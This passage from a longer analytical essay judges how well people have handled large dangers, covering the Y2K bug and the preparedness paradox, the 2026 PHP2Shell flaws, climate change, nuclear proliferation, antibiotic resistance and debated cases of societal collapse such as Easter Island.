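The fairest score is therefore "unresolved." Everyday safety has improved, so "failed" would be too harsh, but the 1977 influenza alone did major harm, which rules out "prevented." Biological weapons need a separate entry because a country could give them up and still have careless laboratories.

The score leaves out Covid-19, whose origin is still disputed. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025 an expert group advising WHO said the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested. If the virus did come from a laboratory, the score should be "failed", because countries have reported more than seven million deaths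 from Covid-19.

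## The year 2000 computer problem and success that looks like a false alarm

Successes that people later dismiss as false alarms make the historical record look worse than it was, the opposite of the effect of hidden accidents. The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, may be one of these successes. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were the reason. Even optimists disagree about whether the danger was real.

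### How two missing digits cause failures

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of each year. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the programmers expected owners to replace the equipment and software before the missing digits caused problems, but many owners did not.

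A program that subtracts two-digit years works only until the century changes. In 1999 it would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64. A year later it would get 00 − 35 = −35. It might then stop, or drop the minus sign, treat the person as 35 and refuse them a pension. A program that sorted records by date would put January 2000 before December 1999, so a program that deleted the oldest records could delete the newest instead.

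Programs that processed dates in 2000 or later failed before the year 2000 arrived. In 1997 a grocery shop in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills, which kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

The repair was simple in principle. As The New York Review of Books explained before the deadline, programmers had to find every two-digit year and make it four digits long, but the dates were in obscure places in all kinds of programs. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits but changed how the program read them, for instance treating 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. Engineers also had to check equipment with built-in chips, and nobody knew how many of the world's roughly 50 billion chips had the fault.

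Companies and government departments did most of this work on their own systems. President Clinton appointed an official to coordinate the American effort, the British government set up Action 2000 to advise businesses, and the United Nations and the World Bank backed an international centre. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost at about $300 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts it close to £400 billion, roughly twice as much. The United States alone spent over $100 billion, according to the press report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. These totals are rough, partly because many firms used the deadline as a reason to buy new systems that they would soon have needed anyway.

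### The preparedness paradox

When the year 2000 began with few serious computer failures, many people decided that programmers and consultants had invented the danger to make money. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been real. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) predicted that if the world avoids a climate catastrophe, people who denied the danger will say they were right all along.

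The paradox works against survivorship bias because it removes real successes from the list. It mostly affects dangers that people prevented, since dangers that they ended late had victims, which shows that the dangers were real. Suppose that of 100 real dangers, people prevented 20, ended 20 late and never controlled the other 60. If later writers dismiss half of the prevented ones as false alarms, 90 dangers are left. The share that people prevented falls from 20% to 11%, while the share that they either prevented or ended late falls only from 40% to 33%.

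Anyone whose predicted disaster fails to happen can claim that the precautions worked. If the year 2000 danger was real and the repairs had a 90% chance of working, there was a 90% chance of a quiet New Year, compared with 100% if there was no danger. The quiet New Year is therefore very weak evidence about whether the danger was real, and it slightly favours the sceptics. Better evidence has to come from what repairers found and what happened to people who made no repairs.

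### Countries and firms that did little

The economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending on repairs had been "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". Sceptics like him point out that countries that did much less, such as Russia, Italy and South Korea, had few problems. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had made no repairs, yet on Monday 3 January 2000 the government agency that helps such businesses received only about 40 calls about computer trouble, roughly the usual number.

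The 40 calls do not show that small firms had no faults, because an owner with a broken till would probably have called the shop that sold it. They are better evidence against a widespread breakdown. If even one in 100 of those firms had been unable to trade, people would have noticed 15,000 firms in trouble.

Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The CFO argued that poorer countries, as well as Russia and eastern Europe, depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Countries that started late could also use fixes that others had already made. A firm that ran only standard software might need only its supplier's update, which someone else had paid to develop.

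An invented example shows how much these two effects could matter. Country A has 1,000 vital computer systems and repairs 950 of them. Country B has 50 and repairs none, but 40 of them run on software that foreign suppliers have already fixed. If one in ten of the systems still faulty fails badly, A has five bad failures and B has one. B seems wise to have done nothing, although A's repairs prevented 95 bad failures.

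Italy and South Korea are harder to explain this way, because both were rich countries that used computers heavily. They may have done more than outsiders realised. The experts in the press report said estimates of other countries' readiness had often relied on scarce or vague data, and many governments had worked hard in the last few months. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts might have assumed the rest of the world did business as Americans did. But if nobody knew how much Italy and South Korea had repaired, their quiet New Year is poor evidence for either side.

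Organisations also had reasons to keep quiet about faults. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee on Y2K, said many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

### Failures that did happen

The most serious known failure in Britain was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, where a computer used blood tests and the mother's age to estimate the chance that her baby would have Down's syndrome. That chance rises from about one in 1,500 at age 20 to about one in 100 at 40. From January 2000 the computer got women's ages wrong, and staff did not notice until May. By then it had produced wrong results for more than 150 women. Four women were not offered further tests because the computer had wrongly put them at low risk, and they had babies with Down's syndrome.

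Most other failures were brief. In the last days of 1999, about 10,000 card machines in British shops stopped taking payments because they checked dates a few days ahead. An American spy satellite was out of action for a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*. Rankin writes in the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* that The Gambia, a poor country, did have major problems.

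Official reviewers concluded that the repairs had worked. The US Senate committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), backed by the United Nations and the World Bank, wrote that the fault would otherwise have "significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world". In its review that spring, the British government also presented its programme as a success. All three bodies had urged people to make repairs, so they had an interest in finding that the repairs had worked.

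### What comparison would settle it

The ideal experiment would have taken many organisations with the same faulty programs, chosen at random which of them made repairs, and recorded every failure during 2000. No government would have allowed this for hospitals or power stations. A more realistic study would compare firms of similar size in the same industry and country, using the same kinds of software, and follow them for the whole year, because some failures, like the one in Sheffield, were not found in the first weekend. No such study seems to exist, and comparisons between countries do not separate the effect of repairs from differences in wealth, software and how honestly countries reported failures.

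Engineers ran one useful experiment by setting the clocks forward on systems still in use. When Chrysler tried this at a car factory in Michigan, the security system shut down so that nobody could get in or out, and the workers' time clocks stopped working. Tests like this showed that many faults were real, but not how much harm they would have done before somebody fixed them.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they question whether every system had to be repaired in advance. In a reply to Quiggin's blog post *Y2K*, someone who had worked on the Australian repairs wrote that parts of the welfare system would probably have crashed or left many people unpaid, but that fixing this would have taken hours or days. If so, it might have been cheaper to repair only vital systems in advance and the others after they failed.

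Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it works well when failures come one at a time, but Y2K failures would have come together, and the same programmers would have had to fix them all. If 1,000 systems fail on the same morning and the available programmers can fix 50 a day, the last owner waits 20 days. The commenter's estimate of hours or days may therefore be too low for a country that had repaired nothing. But some of the $300 billion surely paid to fix faults that would have done little harm, and Quiggin could be right about most of the spending even if the danger was real.

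### A test for averted disasters

Three questions help to tell an averted disaster from a false alarm:

1. Was there a known mechanism by which the harm would have happened?
2. Did the people who took precautions find the fault they were looking for?
3. Did harm follow where precautions were missing?

The third question matters most because it is the only one about actual harm. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign fails it, since about four in five Americans went unvaccinated and no epidemic came. Ozone depletion passes easily, because the ozone hole opened before the treaty took effect.

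Y2K clearly passes the first two tests. The evidence on the third is mixed. The unrepaired systems in Sheffield and in British shops caused real trouble, but most organisations that made few repairs had little or none. This fits a danger that was real but smaller than the most pessimistic forecasters believed.

The test cannot show that precautions worked if they covered everyone, because there is no unprotected group for comparison. The most complete successes are therefore the hardest to prove.

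### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A similar argument started in the autumn of 2026 over two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the more serious one. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server without a password.

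A developer had noticed the first signs of the fault in 2024. At the time, nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on one. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026 OpenAI and a researcher at the security firm Calif separately reported the same underlying fault, and the Calif researcher showed that an attacker could use it to take over a server. The maintainers planned to release the fixes once the largest web hosts had them, but word leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned date, and they published the fixes the next day.

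Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Reinboth, in *Die KI-Hackingwelle, verständlich erklärt*, lists the port of Rotterdam, 32 British public services and Japan's largest bank among those that went offline, and says they did so because they feared a hack rather than in response to one.

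The expected wave of break-ins did not come that month. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of attempted attacks, none of which had worked, according to German, Dutch and Japanese officials. (PHP2Shell is the nickname of the two flaws.) *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cited experts who said that most of the published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks by 26 October, but these were on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. By then, two security companies had withdrawn reports of real break-ins.

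In a later and more solid case, hackers suspected of links to China used the flaws to take over 25 servers and get into a network connected to the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, seems to describe the same attack and counted 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

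Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concluded that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". He credited early fixes at the biggest hosts, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck must have mattered, since he also reported that millions of websites and servers still lacked the fixes. Like the small firms that ignored Y2K, most of those servers seem to have been unharmed in the first days, although a careful intruder could have gone unnoticed.

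By December, journalists had not settled how serious the PHP attack had been. The 4 November headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) included the claim that a new form of the attack "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria".

The PHP flaws do about as well as Y2K on the three questions. The mechanism was known, auditors built working attacks, and some unprotected servers were harmed. But two flaws do not warrant a separate entry on a list of dangers, any more than one plane crash does. They belong under cyberattacks, a danger that is plainly unresolved.

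### How to score the year 2000 problem

Y2K belongs on the list if informed people at the time thought it could do harm on a large scale, and many did, because they feared for power supplies and hospitals. Its score then depends on which explanation is right. The effect is easy to see in an imaginary list of ten other dangers, of which people prevented two:

| Reading of Y2K | Score | Share of dangers prevented |
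|---|---|---|
| Real danger, repaired in time | Prevented | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| False alarm | Not counted | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The year 2000 problem seems better scored as "prevented" than as a false alarm, with moderate confidence. The faults were real, many would have caused failures at the same time, and the known harm was far below 1,000 deaths or serious injuries. Forecasts that civilisation would collapse were probably false alarms, but they were not why most organisations checked systems such as payroll.

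Y2K was also easier to control than most dangers on the list. Everyone knew the deadline decades in advance, and an organisation that ignored it would suffer many of the consequences itself. Unlike the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes, firms facing Y2K therefore had a reason to make repairs even if their rivals did not.

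## How to score climate change, nuclear proliferation and antibiotic resistance

Unlike the year 2000 problem, most large dangers have no date after which anyone can check the result. Governments have worried for decades about climate change, the spread of nuclear weapons and bacteria that resist antibiotics, and none of these dangers is over. Someone calculating how often people manage large dangers could leave these three out, count them as successes because the worst has not happened, or count them as failures because the danger remains.

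### Why leaving out open cases biases the rate

Medical statisticians face the same problem. When a five-year trial of a cancer drug ends, many patients are still alive, and nobody knows how long they will live. Statisticians call these cases censored, because they know only that the patient lived for at least five years. Dropping the living patients would be absurd, since only the dead would remain. Survival analysis methods use the partial information that censored cases provide.

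The same methods work for dangers. Suppose a researcher follows ten dangers to see how many come under control within 20 years of the first warning. Two do in the first decade. Three others are recent, so the researcher has only ten years of records for them. Of the remaining five, two come under control in the second decade and three do not.

| Treatment of the six open cases | Share controlled within 20 years |
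|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Use survival analysis | 52% |

The researcher calculates the last figure one decade at a time. Eight of the ten dangers were still uncontrolled after their first decade. Five of those eight have longer records, and three of the five were still uncontrolled after their second. The share still uncontrolled after two decades is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, which leaves 52% controlled. This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that the three recent dangers will be controlled in their second decade at the same rate as the older five. If newer dangers are harder to control, 52% is too high.

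Leaving out open cases favours whichever outcome tends to come sooner. A nuclear war would close the nuclear case as a failure within hours, while lasting control might take a century to establish. For slow dangers, usually only success has a clear date. Industrial countries stopped making CFCs in 1996, but there will be no day on which people have definitively failed to control climate change. A list of closed cases will therefore contain too few slow failures.

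Scoring a case too early is also a mistake. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. A coder who scored antibiotic resistance in 1975 would have found that drug companies had stayed ahead of the bacteria by introducing new antibiotics, and might well have counted the case as a success. But very few new classes of antibiotic have reached patients since the 1980s.

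### Three scoring rules

Survival analysis takes account of how long a case has been open, but not of how well it is going. Coders could judge that by any of three rules:

- **The no-action rule** compares the danger with what it would have been if nobody had acted.
- **The goal rule** compares it with the goal that governments set.
- **The trend rule** asks whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

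The case for the no-action rule is that the track-record argument is about what people's efforts achieve, and the other two rules don't measure that. A doctor who keeps someone with an incurable disease alive for 20 years has achieved a lot, even though it wouldn't count as a cure. But nobody can observe what would have happened if people had done nothing, and a coder who imagines a bad enough alternative can score almost any result as a success.

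Goals are written and dated, so a coder cannot adjust them after seeing the outcome. They also show what the people responsible thought would be good enough. But a government can pass by promising very little, or fail after doing a great deal because it promised more.

A trend is often the best available clue to how an unresolved case will end, and using it doesn't require guessing what would otherwise have happened or relying on a politician's promise. But trends reverse, and most dangers have several measures that can move in different directions.

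### Climate change

For years, many people assumed that a world without climate action would follow RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Climate modellers have now dropped it. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios for the next round of international climate assessments in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They call emissions as high as RCP8.5's "implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions, but add that plausibility is a subjective judgement.

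President Trump said this showed that the UN's projections had been wrong, which would make RCP8.5 a false alarm. An optimist could instead call it a disaster that people averted. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, accepts neither account in full. According to the paper, RCP8.5 was never the most likely result of doing nothing. Its developers chose it to represent the high end of the no-action scenarios, at around the 90th percentile, and other researchers then mistook it for a forecast.

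How much credit people get for limiting warming depends heavily on the scenario used for comparison. Current policies point to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than in RCP8.5 but only 0.7°C less than in the average no-action scenario of about 3.5°C. Hausfather and colleagues prefer the smaller figure. On that basis, people have come nearly half of the way from 3.5°C to 2°C. On the RCP8.5 basis, they would have come about two-thirds of the way to 2°C from a starting point of about 4.5°C.

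Climate policy accounts for only part of the 0.7°C improvement. Hausfather and colleagues think clean energy would have become cheaper without the Paris Agreement of 2015, though they also point out that governments had helped to make it cheap. American public money paid for early solar research, German and Japanese subsidies created a market, and Chinese investment then cut the price sharply. Some of those governments were as concerned with oil supplies or exports as with the climate. The improvement could also shrink. In a scenario where governments undo their policies and clean energy spreads more slowly, warming reaches about 3.3°C.

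Climate change is a failure so far by the goal rule. Governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to stop at 1.5°C. Long-term warming has already reached 1.4°C, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers passing 1.5°C "unavoidable", according to the summary of its annual assessment reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The most ambitious path that UNEP still thinks possible would have warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require countries to cut their emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges add up to a cut of 11–15%.

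UNEP's projections for 2100 have not improved much lately. The figures below for the first two years come from *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, a summary by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. Those for 2026 come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

| Year of UNEP report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
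|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025, so small movements from one year to the next mean little.

Whether carbon dioxide emissions are rising or falling depends on what the coder measures. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Oil accounts for much of the fall, probably because the conflict in Iran disrupted supplies. But emissions from peat fires and damaged forests have risen, so total carbon dioxide emissions will reach 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that this is the highest total in history.

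Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. UNEP, which also counts methane and other greenhouse gases, found that 63 countries had cut their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes over the decade, while 124 had increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

The danger from climate change keeps growing even when emissions grow more slowly, because carbon dioxide accumulates. Warming continues until emissions fall to about zero, and in the scenario closest to current policies it reaches 3.7°C by 2150. Climate change therefore counts as a failure under the trend rule too, though a coder who looked only at the growth rate of emissions would call the trend encouraging.

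### Nuclear proliferation

On 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) reports that he then said he could imagine as many as 25 during the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

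Non-proliferation looks like a great success by the no-action rule, and many countries did give up nuclear weapons or their work towards them. Historians have found about 30 countries that at least explored building nuclear weapons, of which ten built them. Sweden gave up its research in the 1960s. Taiwan and South Korea stopped under American pressure, Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes when they ended their rivalry, and Libya surrendered its equipment after 2003. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union to Russia. Survivorship bias usually hides failures, but here it hides successes, because the countries that have the bomb are well known and few people remember the Swedish programme.

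Kennedy's forecast is a doubtful baseline, however. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and predicting what would happen without one, according to a contemporary summary, *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*. Less than five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, so the condition was only partly met. Kennedy also had a reason to choose an alarming number, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. People have prevented 11 cases of proliferation if 20 countries would otherwise have nuclear weapons today, but only one if the true number is ten.

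The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, sets out the goal. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five that had tested them by then promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined. North Korea is the only one to have joined, left and tested a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. The treaty has worked very well as a promise among its members not to acquire weapons, but less well at keeping the number of nuclear-armed states from growing.

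The disarmament half of the bargain is further from its goal. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, largely because the United States and Russia dismantled so many after the Cold War. But the treaties that limited the two largest arsenals are no longer in force. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

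Iran shows why a steady count of nine nuclear-armed states can mislead. It belongs to the NPT and has no known nuclear weapon. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. At the end of 2025, the agency's inspectors had not been able to check what had happened to the material. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it also gave Iran another reason to want one. A coder would have to decide whether control by air strike counts as management.

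Iran also divided the NPT review conference in spring 2026. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that it ended in deadlock, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional disputes. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found in November that NPT members were still split over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Three failed conferences in a row are only a modest bad sign, because the treaty stays in force even when diplomats can't agree on a closing statement.

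No country has joined the nuclear-armed states since North Korea's first test in 2006, whereas a new one appeared about every five years between 1945 and 1964. The trend is good when measured by the number of nuclear-armed countries but bad when measured by the strength of the agreements. The number of countries measures the danger directly, but it can stay the same for 20 years and then change in a day.

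### Antibiotic resistance

An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are vulnerable to it and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so every use of the drug, in a patient or a farm animal, helps resistance to spread. In 2024 an international research group published estimates of the death toll in the *Lancet*. The researchers used two definitions, which differ in what they imagine would have happened otherwise:

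| Deaths from resistant bacteria | Imagined alternative | 1990 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable to resistance | The same infection, but treatable | 1.06 million | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
| Associated with resistance | No infection at all | 4.78 million | 4.71 million | 8.22 million |

The first definition better measures the harm done by resistance, because someone who dies of a resistant infection might have died even if the infection had been treatable. Under that definition, the researchers expect 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

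The total number of deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance was similar in 1990 and 2021, but the world's population grew by about half, so the rate fell from about 20 to about 14 per 100,000 people. Deaths from resistant infections fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people over 70.

Fewer children died mainly because vaccines, clean water and better care meant that fewer of them had dangerous infections, so most of the fall in deaths can't be credited to work on resistance. Resistance itself became more common. The no-action rule gives no clear score here because nobody has a good estimate of how common resistance would be if doctors had never tried to prescribe more carefully.

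In September 2024, members of the UN General Assembly promised to cut annual deaths associated with antibiotic resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.5 million. They also agreed that at least 70% of the antibiotics people take should be basic drugs that are less likely to cause resistance. Deaths in 2021 were 5% below the 2019 baseline, but measures against Covid-19 had also suppressed other infections. If deaths rise in a straight line from 2021 to the 2050 forecast, they will reach about 5.8 million in 2030, well above the goal. Strictly, a coder using the goal rule has to wait until 2030 to score the outcome.

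Antibiotic resistance is getting worse. WHO reported in 2025 that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to antibiotic treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations WHO tracked. Hospitals in poorer countries often test only patients whose treatment has already failed, so one in six is too high for infections in general, but this does not obviously explain the rise.

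New drugs could change the trend, as they did for Fleming's generation. In 2025 WHO counted 90 antibacterial medicines in clinical trials, down from 97 two years earlier. It considered only 15 of them innovative, and only five worked against any of the bacteria it ranks as most critical.

AI is already helping chemists find candidate antibiotics. In August 2025 James Collins of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues reported in *Cell* that they had used generative AI to design more than 36 million possible compounds and had made a small number of them in the laboratory. One worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea in mice, and another against MRSA, a resistant bacterium that causes many hospital infections. Neither had been through human trials.

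Finding molecules is only part of the difficulty, though. Doctors sensibly reserve a new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs cannot help, so its developer sells very little. The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy ten months later. Britain now pays some manufacturers a fixed annual fee, however much of the drug its doctors use. If other large countries did the same, candidate drugs found with AI would have a much better chance of reaching patients.

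Antibiotic resistance will not end, because bacteria will go on evolving, so a coder cannot wait for it to end before scoring it. At best, people can keep finding new drugs faster than bacteria become resistant to existing ones. They did so from the 1940s to about the 1970s, but have not since.

### The range of scores

| Danger | No-action rule | Goal rule | Trend rule | Outcome category | Other defensible category |
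|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Partial success | Failure | Failure, but slowing | Unresolved | Failed |
| Nuclear proliferation | Success, size unknown | Mixed | Mixed | Unresolved | Prevented |
| Antibiotic resistance | Unclear | Due in 2030, probably a failure | Failure | Unresolved | Failed |

"Unresolved" seems the better score for nuclear proliferation while inspectors cannot account for Iran's uranium. A generous coder could call it "prevented", because the rapid spread that Kennedy feared never came and no country that acquired nuclear weapons after 1963 has used them in war. Climate change and antibiotic resistance have both done major harm, so neither can be scored as "prevented", and neither is close enough to being under control to count as "ended late".

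Choosing between "unresolved" and "failed" is harder, and the choice affects tobacco too. Under the cut-offs used for leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco, a harmful activity that has fallen by less than half counts as a failure. By that standard climate change is a failure, since emissions have not fallen. But most of the possible warming is still to come, and countries can still prevent much of it, so "failed" seems premature. Much of the future death toll from smoking can also still be prevented, so a coder who scores climate change as "unresolved" for this reason should move tobacco from "failed" to "unresolved" as well.

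How much this matters depends on the length of the list. Suppose it has ten other dangers, all of them closed, and people controlled five:

| Treatment of the three open dangers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Count all three as failures | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Count only proliferation as a success | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Count all three as successes | 8 of 13 (62%) |

A coder can reach the last row only by using the no-action rule and giving people the benefit of the doubt on antibiotics. An optimist who does that should say so, because most people who hear that humanity "managed" a danger will assume it is no longer getting worse.

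## Whether collapsed societies belong on the list

The famous examples of societies said to have destroyed themselves, such as Easter Island and the Maya, have not held up well under scrutiny, and none meets all the standards that modern dangers have to meet. Pessimists still have a reason to add them to the record. Climate change, nuclear proliferation and antibiotic resistance have not destroyed any society so far, but some much older societies may have destroyed themselves by felling their forests or wearing out their soil. Leaving them out could be survivorship bias, since only surviving societies can draw up a list.

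### Diamond and Tainter

The geographer Jared Diamond made the best-known case in *Collapse* (2005). He defines collapse as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for a long time. Three of his examples are especially famous:

- The people of Easter Island cut down their trees, partly to move giant statues, until they had no wood for seagoing canoes. Famine, war and cannibalism followed. Diamond blames environmental damage alone.
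- The Maya of Central America cleared hillsides to feed a growing population and fought one another while the climate became drier. They abandoned many of their great cities around the ninth century.
- Norse farmers in Greenland damaged their thin pastures, lost their trade with Europe and faced a colder climate and hostile neighbours. Diamond adds that they refused to eat fish. They disappeared in the fifteenth century.

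Diamond also describes societies that avoided collapse. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns restored its forests, and the people of Tikopia, a tiny Pacific island, learned to live within the island's resources.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a more general theory in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and canals. They tend to make the most useful additions first, so later ones bring smaller returns. Suppose a kingdom's first 100 officials raise the harvest by 1,000 tonnes, the next 100 by 400 and the next 100 by 100. If each official's household consumes two tonnes, the last 100 households consume 200 tonnes, but their officials add only 100 to the harvest. A kingdom that keeps adding officials will have less and less in reserve for a drought or an invasion, and its farmers may reasonably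 decide they would be better off without it.

### Easter Island without a crash

According to the theory Diamond made famous, about 15,000 people lived on Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, before a crash in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated a population of between 1,500 and 3,000, so the island would have lost 80–90% of its people.

In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues tested this with DNA. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders from remains that collectors had brought to a Paris museum in 1877 and 1935. These islanders were probably born after the supposed crash and before the 1860s, so if the crash happened, their DNA should show traces of it.

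People in a small population share many ancestors, so they carry more of the same combinations of genetic variants. The researchers used these combinations to estimate how the breeding population had changed over 100 generations. It was smallest about 800 years before the 15 people were born, presumably when a few Polynesians settled the island, and then it grew steadily.

More than one population history could produce such a curve, so the researchers also simulated crashes of different sizes and analysed the simulated genomes in the same way. The real genomes best matched simulations without a crash in the 1600s and did not match those in which only 10–50% of the islanders survived.

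A smaller loss is still possible, because a second genetic measure ruled out only crashes that killed at least 80% of the population. The method also cannot convert the size of the breeding population into a head count. But radiocarbon dates from the island also count against a collapse. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* reports fairly steady growth until after Europeans arrived, though there were too few dates to choose between four rival models. The question was still open shortly before that paper appeared, when *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) treated the island as a case of collapse.

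Archaeologists and historians had attacked Diamond's account earlier, in *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee. Its contributors argue that past societies usually changed and adapted. Critics of the Easter Island story blame rats that came with the settlers for much of the deforestation, and outsiders for most of the population loss. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox killed most of the rest, leaving about 110.

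J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that he considers the idea of ecological suicide "part of a colonial narrative". He may be right about why the story spread, but genomes are not evidence of that, or of what happened to the forest, which the islanders did lose.

### Climate and self-made damage

Drought clearly contributed to the Maya collapse. Nicholas Evans and colleagues estimated in 2018, from minerals in a Mexican lake, that yearly rainfall had fallen by about half. But drought cannot be the whole explanation. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) points out that several other cities in the region thrived in the same dry conditions. The Ashikaga shogunate in Japan, which was similar to the Maya states in territory and population, also overcame a severe drought.

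The Maya's wars and farming methods may explain why they coped less well. Clearing forest can also reduce rainfall, so they may have caused part of the drought themselves. The number of deaths is hard to estimate because farmers who move from a city to the countryside leave few traces. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

In Greenland, climate seems to have mattered more and self-made damage less. Climate explanations go back at least to 1914, when the oceanographer Otto Pettersson blamed changes he attributed to the Moon and Sun, according to Degroot (2022). The settlers did harm their pastures, but analysis of their bones shows that they ate increasing amounts of seafood, mainly seal, over the centuries. Diamond replied to his critics in 2010 that it makes no sense to call a society resilient when everyone in it ends up dead. That is fair for Greenland, although some of the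 Norse may have left by ship.

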